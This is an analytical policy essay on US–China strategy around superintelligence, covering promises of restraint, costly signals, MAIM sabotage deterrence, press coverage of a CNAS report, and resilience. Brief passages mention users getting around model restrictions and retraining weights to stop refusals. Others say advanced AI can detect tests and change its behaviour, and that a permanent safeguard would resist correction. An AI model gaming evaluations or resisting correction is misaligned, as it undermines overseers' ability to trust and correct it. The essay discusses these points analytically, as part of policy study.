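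The outcome may therefore depend on whether both governments see the danger and each knows that the other does. If only one is worried, it may pause while the other races, or decide to use force. Roussel et al. and Abraham et al. leave such differences in belief for future work. A worried government would also have to recognize the danger in its own project, because destroying a rival's would not make anyone safe if the attacker then hurried to finish its own.

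## Whether the leading state can make a credible promise of restraint

If rivals cannot agree to prevent a shift in power, the state that stands to gain from it could promise not to abuse its new strength. Most writing on this idea is about what the United States, which leads in AI, could promise China. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Liam Patell and Oliver Guest examine a policy of restraint, under which the United States would not threaten its rivals' survival even after gaining the power to do so. It could still build superintelligence and profit from it. They argue that restraint would serve American interests, because a preventive war would do the United States great harm even if it won.

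A credible American promise not to threaten the Chinese state's survival would remove the most dangerous motive for a preventive attack, because such a threat is the most likely reason for Chinese leaders to risk nuclear war. Other motives would remain, since a restrained America could still press China for concessions over Taiwan or trade.

China would also have to believe that the promise covered what American companies build. According to Patell and Guest, Chinese military researchers consistently linked AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program that mastered the board game Go, to American state power. A promise from Washington could therefore matter even though private companies lead the race.

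### Why the promise may not outlast the shift

Patell and Guest identify two main obstacles to a credible promise of restraint. They call one the power shift problem, in which a penalty that looks severe today may look trivial once the United States has superintelligence. If AI made the American economy ten times as large, losing $1 trillion would hurt about as much as losing $100 billion does now.

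They call the other the type shift problem. In game theory, a state's type is the set of characteristics its rival cannot observe, such as how much it would like to dominate others. Standard models assume that a type never changes, but elections bring new people to power, and those already in power may want more once they can get it. No official has ever held a decisive strategic advantage, so even a long record of restraint is weak evidence of how someone would use one. Rendall and colleagues add that an American monopoly on superintelligence could empower a dictator within the United States.

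A large enough penalty would solve both problems, because it would deter a government whether it was aggressive from the start or became aggressive later. Proving that the present government is peaceful would not solve either problem.

### Four kinds of costly signal

A state can back up a promise with a costly signal, an action that reveals or changes its intentions because it is expensive to take or to go back on. Patell and Guest use a classification by the political scientist Kai Quek, which depends on when the state pays and whether its later behavior affects the bill:

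| Signal | When the state pays | Example | Could it restrain an aggressive state? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, but only if it breaks its promise | A public pledge | Yes, if the penalty is large enough |
| Sunk costs | Now, whatever it does later | Mobilizing troops | No |
| Installment costs | Later, whatever it does | Maintaining a base abroad | No |
| Reducible costs | Now, with a refund if it keeps its promise | A deposit with a third party | Yes, if the deposit is large enough |

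Sunk costs can make a threat believable. A government that mobilizes its army shows that it cares about a dispute, since one with no intention of fighting would be less willing to spend the money. Sunk costs fail as a signal of restraint because an aggressive state has even more reason than a restrained one to avoid a preventive attack, and so would be at least as willing to incur them.

Suppose an attack would leave the leading state with a payoff of 10, whatever its intentions. If it is not attacked, its lead is worth 40 to a restrained state and 100 to an aggressive one, which would use it to dominate its rival. A restrained state would therefore give up as much as 30 to avoid an attack, and an aggressive state as much as 90. If the United States gave up 20 to show its good intentions, China would learn nothing, because either kind of state would do the same. Giving up 50 should alarm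 China, because only an aggressive state would find that worthwhile.

Installment costs fail for the same reason, since the state must bear them whether or not it keeps its promise. An aggressive state would accept them in order to gain dominance, and might stop bearing them once it had a decisive advantage.

Tying hands works differently because it penalizes only a state that breaks its word. Suppose an aggressive state would also get 40 from its lead if it held back, so that dominating its rival would gain it another 60. A penalty above 60 would then outweigh that gain. The restrained state would still be happy to make the promise, because it never expects to incur the penalty. Both kinds of state would promise, so China would not know which kind it faced, but it would have nothing to fear from either. An aggressive state would refuse, and so reveal itself, only if it would rather be attacked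 than hold a lead it could not use to dominate its rival.

A penalty that large is hard to find. The usual one is damage to a government's reputation. Patell and Guest cite a survey experiment by Takei (2025), who concluded that such damage can make assurances credible, but a decisive strategic advantage would be a far greater temptation than governments normally face. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to China, especially if they gained from it. Foreign governments might have little leverage left over a dominant America.

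A smaller penalty would be enough to deter the leading state from breaking its promise if it had less to gain by doing so. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, points out that even a state certain to win a confrontation could lose too much in the process. Subduing China could divert resources from rapid economic growth, end profitable trade and, if some Chinese nuclear weapons survived, put American cities at risk. If these losses cut the gain from domination from 60 to 20, a penalty above 20 would be enough. But superintelligence might also reduce these losses, so China could not count on them to restrain the United States.

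Reducible costs may be more dependable because the state pays in advance. In Quek's example, a government that builds bomb shelters pays for them immediately but recovers part of the cost if war comes, because the shelters reduce its losses. Building them therefore signals that it is ready to fight. To signal restraint, a state would need an investment that pays off only if it holds back, such as a refundable deposit. A deposit above 60 would have the same effect as a penalty above 60, without depending on how angry voters or foreign governments become.

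### What the American government could do now

Several measures would not need new technology. The US government could appoint military leaders with a record of using force cautiously, adopt a formal policy against first strikes with AI-enabled weapons, and keep reassuring China through regular diplomacy. A government can offer reassurances whatever its intentions, so they are weak evidence of what it would do with overwhelming power. But Patell and Guest think that continuous contact could help with the type shift problem by providing fresh evidence that American aims had not changed.

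*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by Michael Mazarr of RAND, proposes that the United States and China formally pledge not to attack each other's AI projects. The pledges would address China's fear that the first state with AGI would sabotage other states' projects. Mazarr thinks the two countries trust each other too little for promises alone to work, but that they could build on these pledges. He also suggests that the United States show restraint with each new AI-enabled capability, which would give China a record to judge if progress is gradual. But an aggressive government could also behave well while it waits for a larger advantage, for the same reason it would pay sunk costs.

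Giving Congress more control over the use of force would make it harder for one president to break the promise. The present limits are loose enough that presidents ordered strikes on Libya in 2011, Syria in 2018 and Iranian nuclear sites in 2025 without congressional approval. A careless reform could also fail to cover AI weapons. Patell and Guest cite a 2014 bill that defined a significant armed conflict as a combat operation involving members of the armed forces and lasting, or likely to last, more than a week. An attack by autonomous weapons might involve no troops and end within hours.

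Secrecy creates another gap, because voters and legislators cannot punish an action they never learn about. The president can limit reports of some covert operations to eight members of Congress. Congress could tighten these rules and those for special access programs, which protect the Pentagon's most secret weapons projects. But China might take new rules for secret AI weapons as a sign that such weapons were close. Patell and Guest think the reassurance would probably outweigh this risk.

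Chinese officials would weigh all of these measures against what American leaders say and do elsewhere. Rendall and colleagues quote the Trump administration's declared aim of "global AI dominance". They also note that the administration has let Nvidia sell its advanced H200 chips to China under certain conditions, which does not look like an all-out race. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller warns that reputations change slowly and that foreign audiences can nearly always find something that fits their suspicions. A Chinese official who already fears American domination could easily remember the slogan and dismiss the chip sales as business.

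### Removing the ability to dominate

What Patell and Guest call foreclosure guarantees would remove the option of domination. If the United States could not threaten China's survival, it would not matter how tempting domination became or who was president. To offer such a guarantee, the United States could try to limit what its AI systems are able to do, or what they will do when asked.

Requiring controls built into AI chips could limit the abilities of AI systems. Researchers have proposed flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, mechanisms that would enforce agreed limits on the systems running on a chip, but in 2025 they estimated that the technology might take several more years to develop. Dangerous abilities would also be hard to separate from useful ones, because skill at designing weapons or breaking into computers may come with general skill at science and programming.

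AI developers could add a clause on sovereignty to their model specifications, the documents that describe how they want their models to behave. The clause could require models to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments. Even an easily removed clause would be some evidence of American intentions. Audits and a public procedure for changing the clause would make its removal slower and easier to notice.

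A promise of restraint would be difficult to word. In the UN Charter and the Shanghai Communiqué of 1972, the United States pledged to respect other countries' sovereignty, but China considers Taiwan part of its territory. Developers might have to decide whether a model that helped defend Taiwan would violate China's sovereignty.

The clause is not a guarantee, because models do not always obey it. Users find ways to get around developers' restrictions. Anyone with a copy of a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, can also cheaply train it to stop refusing. The American government could presumably obtain the weights of any American model.

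China would also need to verify the guarantee. Testing models would not be enough because, as Rendall and colleagues note, advanced systems can often detect tests and sometimes adapt their behavior. The United States might also have models that China did not know about, and inspecting known data centers cannot easily prove that no others exist. To rule out secret projects, China might have to track much of the computing power in the United States, which would make American companies worry about their trade secrets.

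Inventions would be even harder to control. A model that refused all military work could still help engineers develop better sensors, materials or robots, and the armed forces could turn these into weapons without using the model again. To prevent this, the United States would have to keep AI out of much useful science.

The guarantee would also have to survive each new generation of models, since AI systems already help to build their successors. Delaney suggests requiring a model to block any attempt to create a new one without the same safeguard, though he thinks the United States might not want to commit itself that far. Such a rule could conflict with AI safety, because developers want to be able to correct a model that turns out to have the wrong goals, and a safeguard built to survive every later change would resist correction. Someone could also use the same technique to make bad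 principles permanent.

### Deposits and automatic penalties

Patell and Guest also consider more speculative mechanisms, which they think the United States would be very unlikely to accept today. In an escrow arrangement, the United States would deposit something valuable with a third party and lose it if it broke its promise. If the deposit were due back on a fixed date, an aggressive government could wait until then. Patell and Guest therefore suggest AI chips, which the United States could keep indefinitely in a country it did not control and operate remotely. If the United States attacked China, the host country could seize or destroy the chips.

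The power shift problem makes it hard to choose the size of the deposit, because chips that are expensive today could be easy to replace later. The deposit could grow with the economy, or consist of things AI cannot make more plentiful, such as historical treasures. But the threat of losing such treasures seems unlikely to stop a government bent on dominating the world.

An aggressive America might also use force to take back the chips it had deposited abroad. It would have to seize them while attacking China, before the host could react, which would be harder than attacking China alone. The host would need to be strong enough to resist American pressure, too. Chips stored abroad can get caught up in other wars, as Iran's strikes on data centers in the Gulf showed.

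Another proposal is to build weapons that work only in response to an attack. These weapons would reassure China only if they made up most of the American arsenal, and each side would look for ways to fool them. A missile that shuts down outside a permitted area would be easier to build, because a computer can determine its location more easily than it can determine who started a war.

An automatic penalty would not need a custodian. For example, a switch could cut the power to important military data centers if sensors detected an American first strike. Patell and Guest see a partial precedent in the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. If a participant reported a serious violation, UN sanctions would return automatically unless the Security Council voted to keep them suspended. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in 2025, but Russia and China rejected the result. The sanctions still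 depended on other countries to enforce them.

A physical switch would not depend on them, but China might fake evidence of an American attack to shut down American defenses. An override would protect against such tricks and against honest mistakes, but an aggressive government could use it too. The United States might also build new systems without the switch.

### Whether AI could bind its owner

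An advanced AI system might be able to enforce promises between states, which nobody can do now. Rendall and colleagues mention that AGI might let countries make binding commitments, which could help them both cooperate and coerce. For instance, two governments might give a system control over certain weapons or data centers, with instructions to enforce a treaty and ignore orders to break it.

Neither government could be allowed to retrain, replace or deceive the system. An official might deceive it by dividing a forbidden plan into small tasks that each looked harmless. China would also have to be sure that the system controlled everything that mattered, including any secret projects. Foreclosure guarantees face largely the same problems.

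Rendall and colleagues think AGI could help monitor arms control agreements. An AI inspector might be able to examine secret records and report only whether it had found a violation, which would make inspections less intrusive. But both sides would have to trust the inspector, and each would suspect the other of tampering with it.

Timing may be the greatest difficulty, because the commitment has to be in place before one side gains a decisive advantage, and a system reliable enough to enforce it might not exist by then. Delaney finds it hard to imagine anything the United States could say or do beforehand that would bind it afterwards.

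The same technology could make threats binding. Mueller mentions the strategist Herman Kahn's doomsday machine, which would retaliate without waiting for a human decision. A state could use AI to make an extreme threat believable and then demand concessions. Once rivals knew that the United States could make binding commitments, they might also press it for ones that went far beyond respect for their survival. And if a system could not call off a threatened attack, a false alarm could start a war that neither government wanted.

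### How much reassurance a rival needs

A rival that is unsure whether the United States will dominate it might need only partial reassurance, and the appendix to *Demonstrating Restraint* gives a rule for how much. The rival stays at peace if:

p ≤ c/V<sub>B</sub>

Here p is the chance that a restrained government will turn aggressive and dominate the rival, c is what the rival would lose in a preventive war, and V<sub>B</sub> is what it would lose under domination. If c is 40 and V<sub>B</sub> is 100, the rival will tolerate up to a 40% chance of domination. Patell and Guest use the rule to show how a promise backed by penalties can fail when a restrained government turns aggressive. A penalty larger than the gain from domination would deter even an aggressive government, so the rule matters when the penalty is too small to do so.

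The same rule applies to the overall chance of domination. China might doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States would gain one if it were, or that the United States would then use it to threaten China's survival. Suppose China gives each of these an 80% chance. The overall chance of domination is then about 51%, so China attacks. If the United States could reduce only the last figure to 60%, the overall chance would fall to about 38% and China would hold back, even though it still thought a dominant United States would probably threaten its survival.

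Reassurance would be harder if China had fewer doubts or feared domination more. If China were certain that the United States would gain a decisive advantage, the United States would have to reduce the last figure from 80% to 40%. If China considered domination ten times as bad as a preventive war, that figure would have to fall to about 16%, even if China kept its original doubts about the other two.

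A promise not to abuse a decisive advantage could also backfire, because it would suggest that the United States expected to have one. If the promise lowered the last figure to 60% but raised the other two to 90%, the chance of domination would be about 49%, and China would attack after all. This is a reason to prefer measures that make sense without any claim about superintelligence, such as stronger congressional control over war.

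China might also expect American dominance to be temporary. The promise would then have to hold only until China caught up, but a short lead would give an aggressive government a reason to act quickly.

### Protecting AI facilities or leaving them exposed

Mueller points out that a state cannot fully protect its AI facilities and also leave them vulnerable in order to reassure its rivals, as some supporters of MAIM suggest. If China could still destroy American data centers, it could punish the United States for breaking a promise of restraint. Protecting the data centers would make an attack less likely to succeed, but might also make China suspect that the United States was preparing to break its promise.

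The vulnerability of American data centers would reassure China only if China expected to be able to do enough damage when it needed to. A dominant America might have found a way to defend them by then. Mueller adds that such vulnerability would be hard to arrange because the industry is large and mostly owned by private companies.

Dividing c/V<sub>B</sub> by the attack's chance of success in the rule for partial reassurance gives a rough way to compare the two effects. With the same losses as before and an 80% chance of success, China would attack if it put the chance of domination above 50%. If better protection cut the chance of success to 50%, that threshold would rise to 80%. The protection would backfire only if it also raised China's estimate of the chance of domination from below 50% to above 80%.

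On these numbers, protection is the safer choice. This fits the advice of Frelinger and Mueller, who put resilience first, and of Mazarr, who would combine promises of restraint with hardened and dispersed facilities. Spare computing capacity and better ways of tracing cyberattacks should hardly alarm China, since they do little to help the United States attack anyone. Major construction is riskier because it takes years, and a rival that expected to lose its chance to strike might attack before the work was finished.

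## Whether threats against AI projects keep the peace or provoke war

If China cannot trust an American promise about an AI project, it could rely instead on its own ability to stop that project. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is based on this idea. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that a state which makes an aggressive bid for AI dominance should expect its rivals to sabotage that bid. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang co-founded the data company Scale AI. They modeled the name on mutual assured destruction (MAD), the nuclear standoff in which an attack by either side would ruin both.

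If the threat works, neither side has to trust what the other will do once it is strong. A state holds back because it expects to lose its investment, and its rival still has the means to act before power shifts. Debs and Monteiro's model gives the same result for weapons programs that a rival can see clearly.

MAIM also addresses the danger that a state will lose control of its AI, which promises of restraint do not. An American project could threaten China if it succeeded or if the Americans lost control of it. Even a perfectly credible American promise to respect China's sovereignty would ease only the first fear. Hendrycks and colleagues think that both fears would drive states to act, and that MAIM therefore already describes the situation between the leading AI powers.

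*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that a voluntary moratorium is unlikely to hold. Armed forces want the same dangerous capabilities that are supposed to trigger a pause, and without verification each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret. The paper concludes that "without the threat of force, treaties will be reneged."

### From spying to open war

The proposal includes an escalation ladder, a series of increasingly severe steps that a worried state could take. The state would first use espionage to learn what a rival is building. It could then covertly sabotage the rival's AI development, and after that launch open cyberattacks. The next step is physical attacks on data centers or their power plants, though Hendrycks and colleagues think these would probably be unnecessary. The last step is to threaten or attack things that have nothing to do with AI.

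In 2023, before MAIM was proposed, the AI critic Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that countries should be ready to destroy a rogue data center by airstrike. One commenter on *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI* (artificial superintelligence), a forum post about MAIM, called MAIM's escalation ladder a crucial difference between the two proposals. The commenter argued that Yudkowsky had not described any steps short of an airstrike, so neutral readers had little reason to think he understood how much his proposal would involve.

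Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that the leading state could protect itself. A giant underground data center could take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one, and the whole project might cost several hundred billion dollars. Rivals could sabotage the data center during construction, and spies and hackers might still get in once it was finished.

### Conditions for a stable standoff

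Because threats of sabotage could lead to war by mistake, the proposal sets conditions. Each side should explain in advance how it would escalate, so that the other does not misread a cyberattack on an AI project as the start of a larger war. Large data centers should be far from cities. States should also learn to tell a project aimed at superintelligence from a data center that serves ordinary customers, and they could use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections. Hendrycks and colleagues would also like an understanding that neither side will fortify its data centers. They cite as a precedent the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defenses.

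Several of these conditions are agreements, so MAIM still relies on promises, but they are easier to check than a promise about how a government will use overwhelming power. China could watch an American company dig an underground data center and would have years to object, but it cannot observe what a future president will want.

The advice to be open about the ladder is hard to combine with covert sabotage. Training an AI system can go wrong without interference, so a company might never learn that it had been sabotaged. An attack that nobody notices may delay a project, but no government will see it as a warning to stop. A company might also blame China for a training run that failed for ordinary reasons.

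In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr of RAND objects to the comparison with MAD. He argues that the nuclear peace rested on each side's secure ability to strike back, which meant neither could win by striking first. MAIM depends on both sides always being able to strike first. The 1972 treaty left cities exposed but let both countries protect their missiles, for instance on submarines. Under MAIM, states would have to leave the source of their future power exposed.

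The incentive to strike first could grow as AI takes over military work. If a country's best hacking systems run in the data centers its rival threatens, an attack on those data centers would also weaken its ability to retaliate with cyberattacks of its own. In a crisis, each side would have a reason to attack before the other does. Hendrycks and colleagues reply in part that mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) would exist alongside nuclear deterrence, so the victim could still retaliate in other ways. That makes a first strike less attractive, but only because the victim might escalate.

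### Knowing when to act

Three RAND researchers reviewed the proposal in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025). According to Mazarr's later summary, they argued that neither side could tell when the other's AI had reached the dangerous point. Each would watch the other with near paranoia, which might create a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

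Delaney has collected objections from critics at RAND, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, along with possible answers that draw on a reply by Hendrycks and Adam Khoja. One objection is that the United States could expand its computing power and training runs gradually, so that no single step seemed worth a crisis. The obvious red line is the point at which AI systems do all AI research by themselves, but they may reach it just as gradually. AI already does much of that work while people still choose the priorities.

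A threat may deter even if it doesn't specify exactly what would trigger it. Nobody knows exactly what a Russian aircraft would have to do before a NATO country shot it down, but Russia would probably be bolder if it knew that nobody would ever shoot. A state could also show where its limits are by starting with small acts of sabotage and leaving time to negotiate.

The NATO comparison helps with only part of the problem. Uncertainty about where the line is may make an American government more cautious, but it doesn't help a Chinese government decide whether the line has been crossed. A pilot who strays over a border can also turn back within minutes, while a finished AI system may be impossible to take back. Small acts of sabotage work better as warnings, if the victim notices them and the danger grows slowly enough for several rounds.

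Delaney thinks this is likely. China might notice too late if AI improved too suddenly, and the United States might never gain a decisive advantage if it improved very slowly. But if the takeoff lasted months to years, China would probably have time to respond. He also thinks Chinese leaders could misjudge the situation even with good spies, because many influential people in China doubt that today's kind of AI will lead to superintelligence, and because it is much harder to predict the effects of a new technology than to find out what a company is doing now.

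Preventing attacks on AI projects may require satisfying more than two governments. Hendrycks and colleagues write that a project can expect sabotage if any rival considers it an unacceptable risk, so the most frightened state with the means to act would set the limit for everyone. An understanding between the United States and China would not bind Russia, which Delaney suggests may have more reason than China to attack because it has little chance of competing in AI.

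### The temptation to sprint

A state that reached superintelligence before its rivals could act might be able to block any attack on it. The RAND critics therefore think MAIM could encourage each side to hurry. Whether this temptation outweighs the threat of sabotage depends on how often sabotage would work and how much the state would lose if it did.

Suppose that finishing the system undisturbed is worth 100 to a state. If sabotage merely ruins a training run, the state might lose only 5. Trying would then pay on average as long as its chance of getting through was above about 5% (5 out of 105), so a rival would have to stop about 95% of attempts to deter it. Harsher consequences change the result:

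| What the state loses if its rival stops the project | Chance of getting through that makes an attempt worthwhile | Share of attempts the rival must stop |
|---|---|---|
| 5 (a ruined training run) | 5% | 95% |
| 50 (destroyed data centers) | 33% | 67% |
| 400 (a wider war) | 80% | 20% |

The mildest threats are the easiest to believe, but to deter they have to work nearly every time. A threat of war could deter even if war often failed to stop the project, but few people would believe it. The ladder offers a way around this, because a small act of sabotage might lead to a larger conflict that neither side intended. If a ruined training run also carried a 10% risk of the wider war, the average loss would rise from 5 to 45, and the rival would need to stop only about 69% of attempts. On these numbers, most of the deterrent effect of sabotage comes from the danger of escalation, which the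 saboteur also faces and which is the main reason to fear MAIM.

Mild sabotage could still delay a state's AI project. If each attempt had a 10% chance of succeeding and each failure set the state back six months, it would need seven attempts, or about three and a half years, to have a better than even chance of success. Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to use the standoff to agree on ways to verify what each is doing, and say it is not meant to last for decades. A few years might be enough to reach such an agreement, or for research on keeping advanced AI under control.

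The RAND critics doubt that sabotage could be this reliable, because a serious attack on a whole AI industry would have to reach hundreds of targets. Delaney replies that computing power is still fairly centralized, and that spreading it out or moving it underground would take money and time, during which China might catch up. He adds that China could make the United States distrust its own AI just by claiming to have tampered with it. Both sides may be right about different attacks, since delaying one large project is much easier than crippling an industry.

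### A threat needs a promise too

Deterrence fails if a state expects to be attacked whatever it does. This happens in Root's simplest game, which ends in mutual sabotage. A government in that position gains nothing by slowing down, because its rival would attack its data centers anyway. For MAIM to keep the peace, each state must also believe that it won't be attacked if it holds back.

That belief would be hard to create in a race for commercial and military advantage. China could sabotage an American project because it feared domination or because it wanted to catch up, and the damage wouldn't reveal which. Delaney argues that China would probably provoke a violent response if it attacked American AI while racing ahead with its own. He expects that if China were frightened enough to use sabotage, it would also be willing to limit its own AI in return for an American slowdown. If he is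 right, the best evidence of Chinese leaders' aims would be what they did with their own data centers.

Delaney reduces the case for MAIM to three claims and gives each a rough probability. He thinks there is about a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence. If so, he puts the chance that China would attack American AI development and delay it by at least six months at about 60%. He then gives about a 60% chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that all three claims hold.

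The same figures imply a chance of about 17% that China would carry out such attacks and the United States would not back down (70% of 60%, multiplied by the remaining 40%). Not all of these cases would end in war, but the ratio is worrying for a policy meant to prevent it. Delaney's second claim also requires actual attacks, so his estimate would not fully count cases where the threat alone persuaded the United States to slow down, which is the outcome supporters of MAIM want most.

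Delaney stresses that whether MAIM is desirable is a separate question. He compares a MAIM crisis that ends in nuclear war with a negotiated slowdown and with an uninterrupted American race. People who think a rushed superintelligence would almost certainly escape control might accept considerable risk to force a slowdown, but those who think control is a manageable engineering problem, or who would hate to share the future with the Chinese Communist Party, would not.

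These preferences lead to opposite advice on security. Delaney notes that a supporter of MAIM might not want companies to reach the highest level of cybersecurity, because rivals would see less and might turn from hacking to missiles. Yet Hendrycks and colleagues also want companies to keep powerful models away from terrorists. A company could in principle build defenses that stop criminals but let Chinese intelligence in, though it is hard to imagine one adopting that goal.

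### The CNAS report and its reception in China

American discussion of MAIM usually treats China as the state that might attack. Jacob Stokes, a former national security staffer in the Obama administration, considers the reverse in CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (August 27, 2026). The United States leads by some months, but Stokes thinks China could make a surprise breakthrough. His recommendations include a scenario exercise on what might lead the American government to act against a Chinese AGI project, and what it could do. He also recommends preparing to reverse engineer or steal the technology if China gets it first.

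The report's summary and recommendations do not mention bombing, but news coverage soon focused on it. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, attributes the sentence "Data centers can be bombed with conventional munitions" to Stokes. He also quotes a passage on how a "laggard state" might sabotage the leader's AGI. The passage adds that cyberattacks might not provoke large-scale retaliation. The South China Morning Post, which Wilkins cites, wrote that the report's options included military strikes on Chinese data centers, even before China had AGI.

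Stokes made other widely repeated remarks at an online event on September 3. He said the Defense Department, the National Security Agency and other agencies should start to assess what intelligence they would need to justify such actions. He compared this work to how earlier policymakers learned about nuclear weapons and worked out what the science meant for policy. The comparison was about studying the technology, but some coverage conflated it with the written passages on bombing.

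The report's own analysis gives reasons for caution. It argues that AGI would not automatically bring dominance, because a state would still have to turn it into wealth and military power at a reasonable cost and might not always succeed. It also finds that AGI is the central goal in Silicon Valley but not in China's AI community, although it is moving up the Chinese government's list of priorities. If both points are right, the United States would probably have time to respond to a Chinese breakthrough without bombing.

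On September 4 the Shanghai news website Guancha (观察者网, 2026) published an article with a headline calling the idea "extremely reckless". The phrase came from William Hartung, an American at the Project on Government Oversight, a Washington nonprofit. He had warned that attacking data centers over what they might do in future could start a war between two nuclear powers. Guancha also included the comparison with nuclear weapons, but placed it after the list of possible strikes, so Stokes seemed to be describing the strikes themselves. Guancha acknowledged that a think tank's report is not a decision by the American government, but accused Americans of using threats to militarize a technological competition.

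This was one news site's reaction, and it is weak evidence of how Chinese officials read the report. But it illustrates a difficulty for MAIM, which requires each side's readiness to sabotage the other to be common knowledge. Stokes proposed studying a contingency, but the proposal looked much more like a threat by the time it reached Chinese readers. An official threat would presumably alarm people more, and might strengthen those in Beijing who want to move faster.

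Some critics also argue that governments would never attack a rival's civilian AI projects because doing so would be too abnormal. Delaney replies that accepted ideas can change quickly, since MAD would have sounded absurd in the 1930s. The Iran war has already weakened the objection. *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (Moffet and Travers, 2026) reports that American and Israeli forces bombed at least two data centers in Tehran two days after reports of Iran's drone strikes on Amazon's data centers, though CNN later counted only one Iranian site. Neither side was trying to stop a bid for superintelligence, and Iran has no nuclear weapons, so an attack on American or Chinese soil would still be unprecedented.

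The US and Chinese leaders discussed AI when they met in Beijing in May 2026 and asked officials to set up a channel for further talks. By November, according to Brookings' *What is next for the US-China AI safety dialogue?* (2026), the two countries were moving forward with a formal dialogue and an emergency channel for AI incidents. The emergency channel could help with the mistakes that MAIM makes dangerous, for instance if a company's training run failed and its government suspected sabotage. But a government that had ordered covert sabotage would have strong reason to lie about it.

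### Resilience as the alternative

Mazarr's alternative to MAIM, Resilient Equilibrium, is based on a different forecast, that superintelligence will emerge through many small steps and at different speeds in different fields. Biology and strategic decision-making, for example, may be too complicated for intelligence alone to bring quick gains, and new discoveries still have to go through testing and manufacturing. If he is right, no single moment would give one country control over the other, so a preventive attack would have no purpose.

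He is more worried about a series of smaller disasters, such as a terrorist group that makes a pathogen with AI's help or a model that causes serious harm on its own. Destroying a rival's data centers would not protect anyone against most of these. He therefore proposes that the United States:

- exchange pledges of restraint with China;
- improve its intelligence about AI progress and dangerous incidents;
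- keep investing in AI so that it does not fall far behind;
- prepare the whole of society to withstand attacks and accidents.

The last of these is the main one. It includes protecting power grids and other essential services as well as data centers, and training people to cope when systems fail. Mazarr wants to preserve many ways to retaliate, so that no attacker could expect to get away with a sudden strike.

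Frelinger and Mueller's AGI Rideout strategy also draws on the developments that stabilized the nuclear rivalry of the Cold War. They attribute an all-out race to the belief that the first state to reach AGI would gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. They want to make the AI industry more resilient and keep as many options as possible open for later leaders, whatever course AI takes. The strategy does not try to slow AI down, so it offers little to people whose main fear is that someone will lose control of a superintelligent system. For them, one of the main attractions of MAIM is that sabotage might delay AI.

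The choice between threats and resilience depends heavily on whether one country could suddenly gain a decisive lead over the rest. If so, resilience might protect a project that was about to dominate everyone else, but otherwise MAIM would have two nuclear powers threatening each other over a nonexistent danger. Mazarr thinks that neither government currently expects a sudden strategic defeat, though he concedes that a single dramatic threshold could change this. Resilience has the advantage as a starting policy that it would not require anyone to attack because of a mistaken forecast alone.

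Much of it would be useful even if no attack ever came. Jackson (2026) argues in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* that accidents will be a normal part of a world full of AI, and that countries which cope with them better will gain a competitive edge. In his scenarios, even a modest advantage in resilience can grow into a decisive one over time. That gives governments and companies a commercial reason to pay for backup systems and recovery plans, even if they consider a Chinese strike on American data centers very unlikely.
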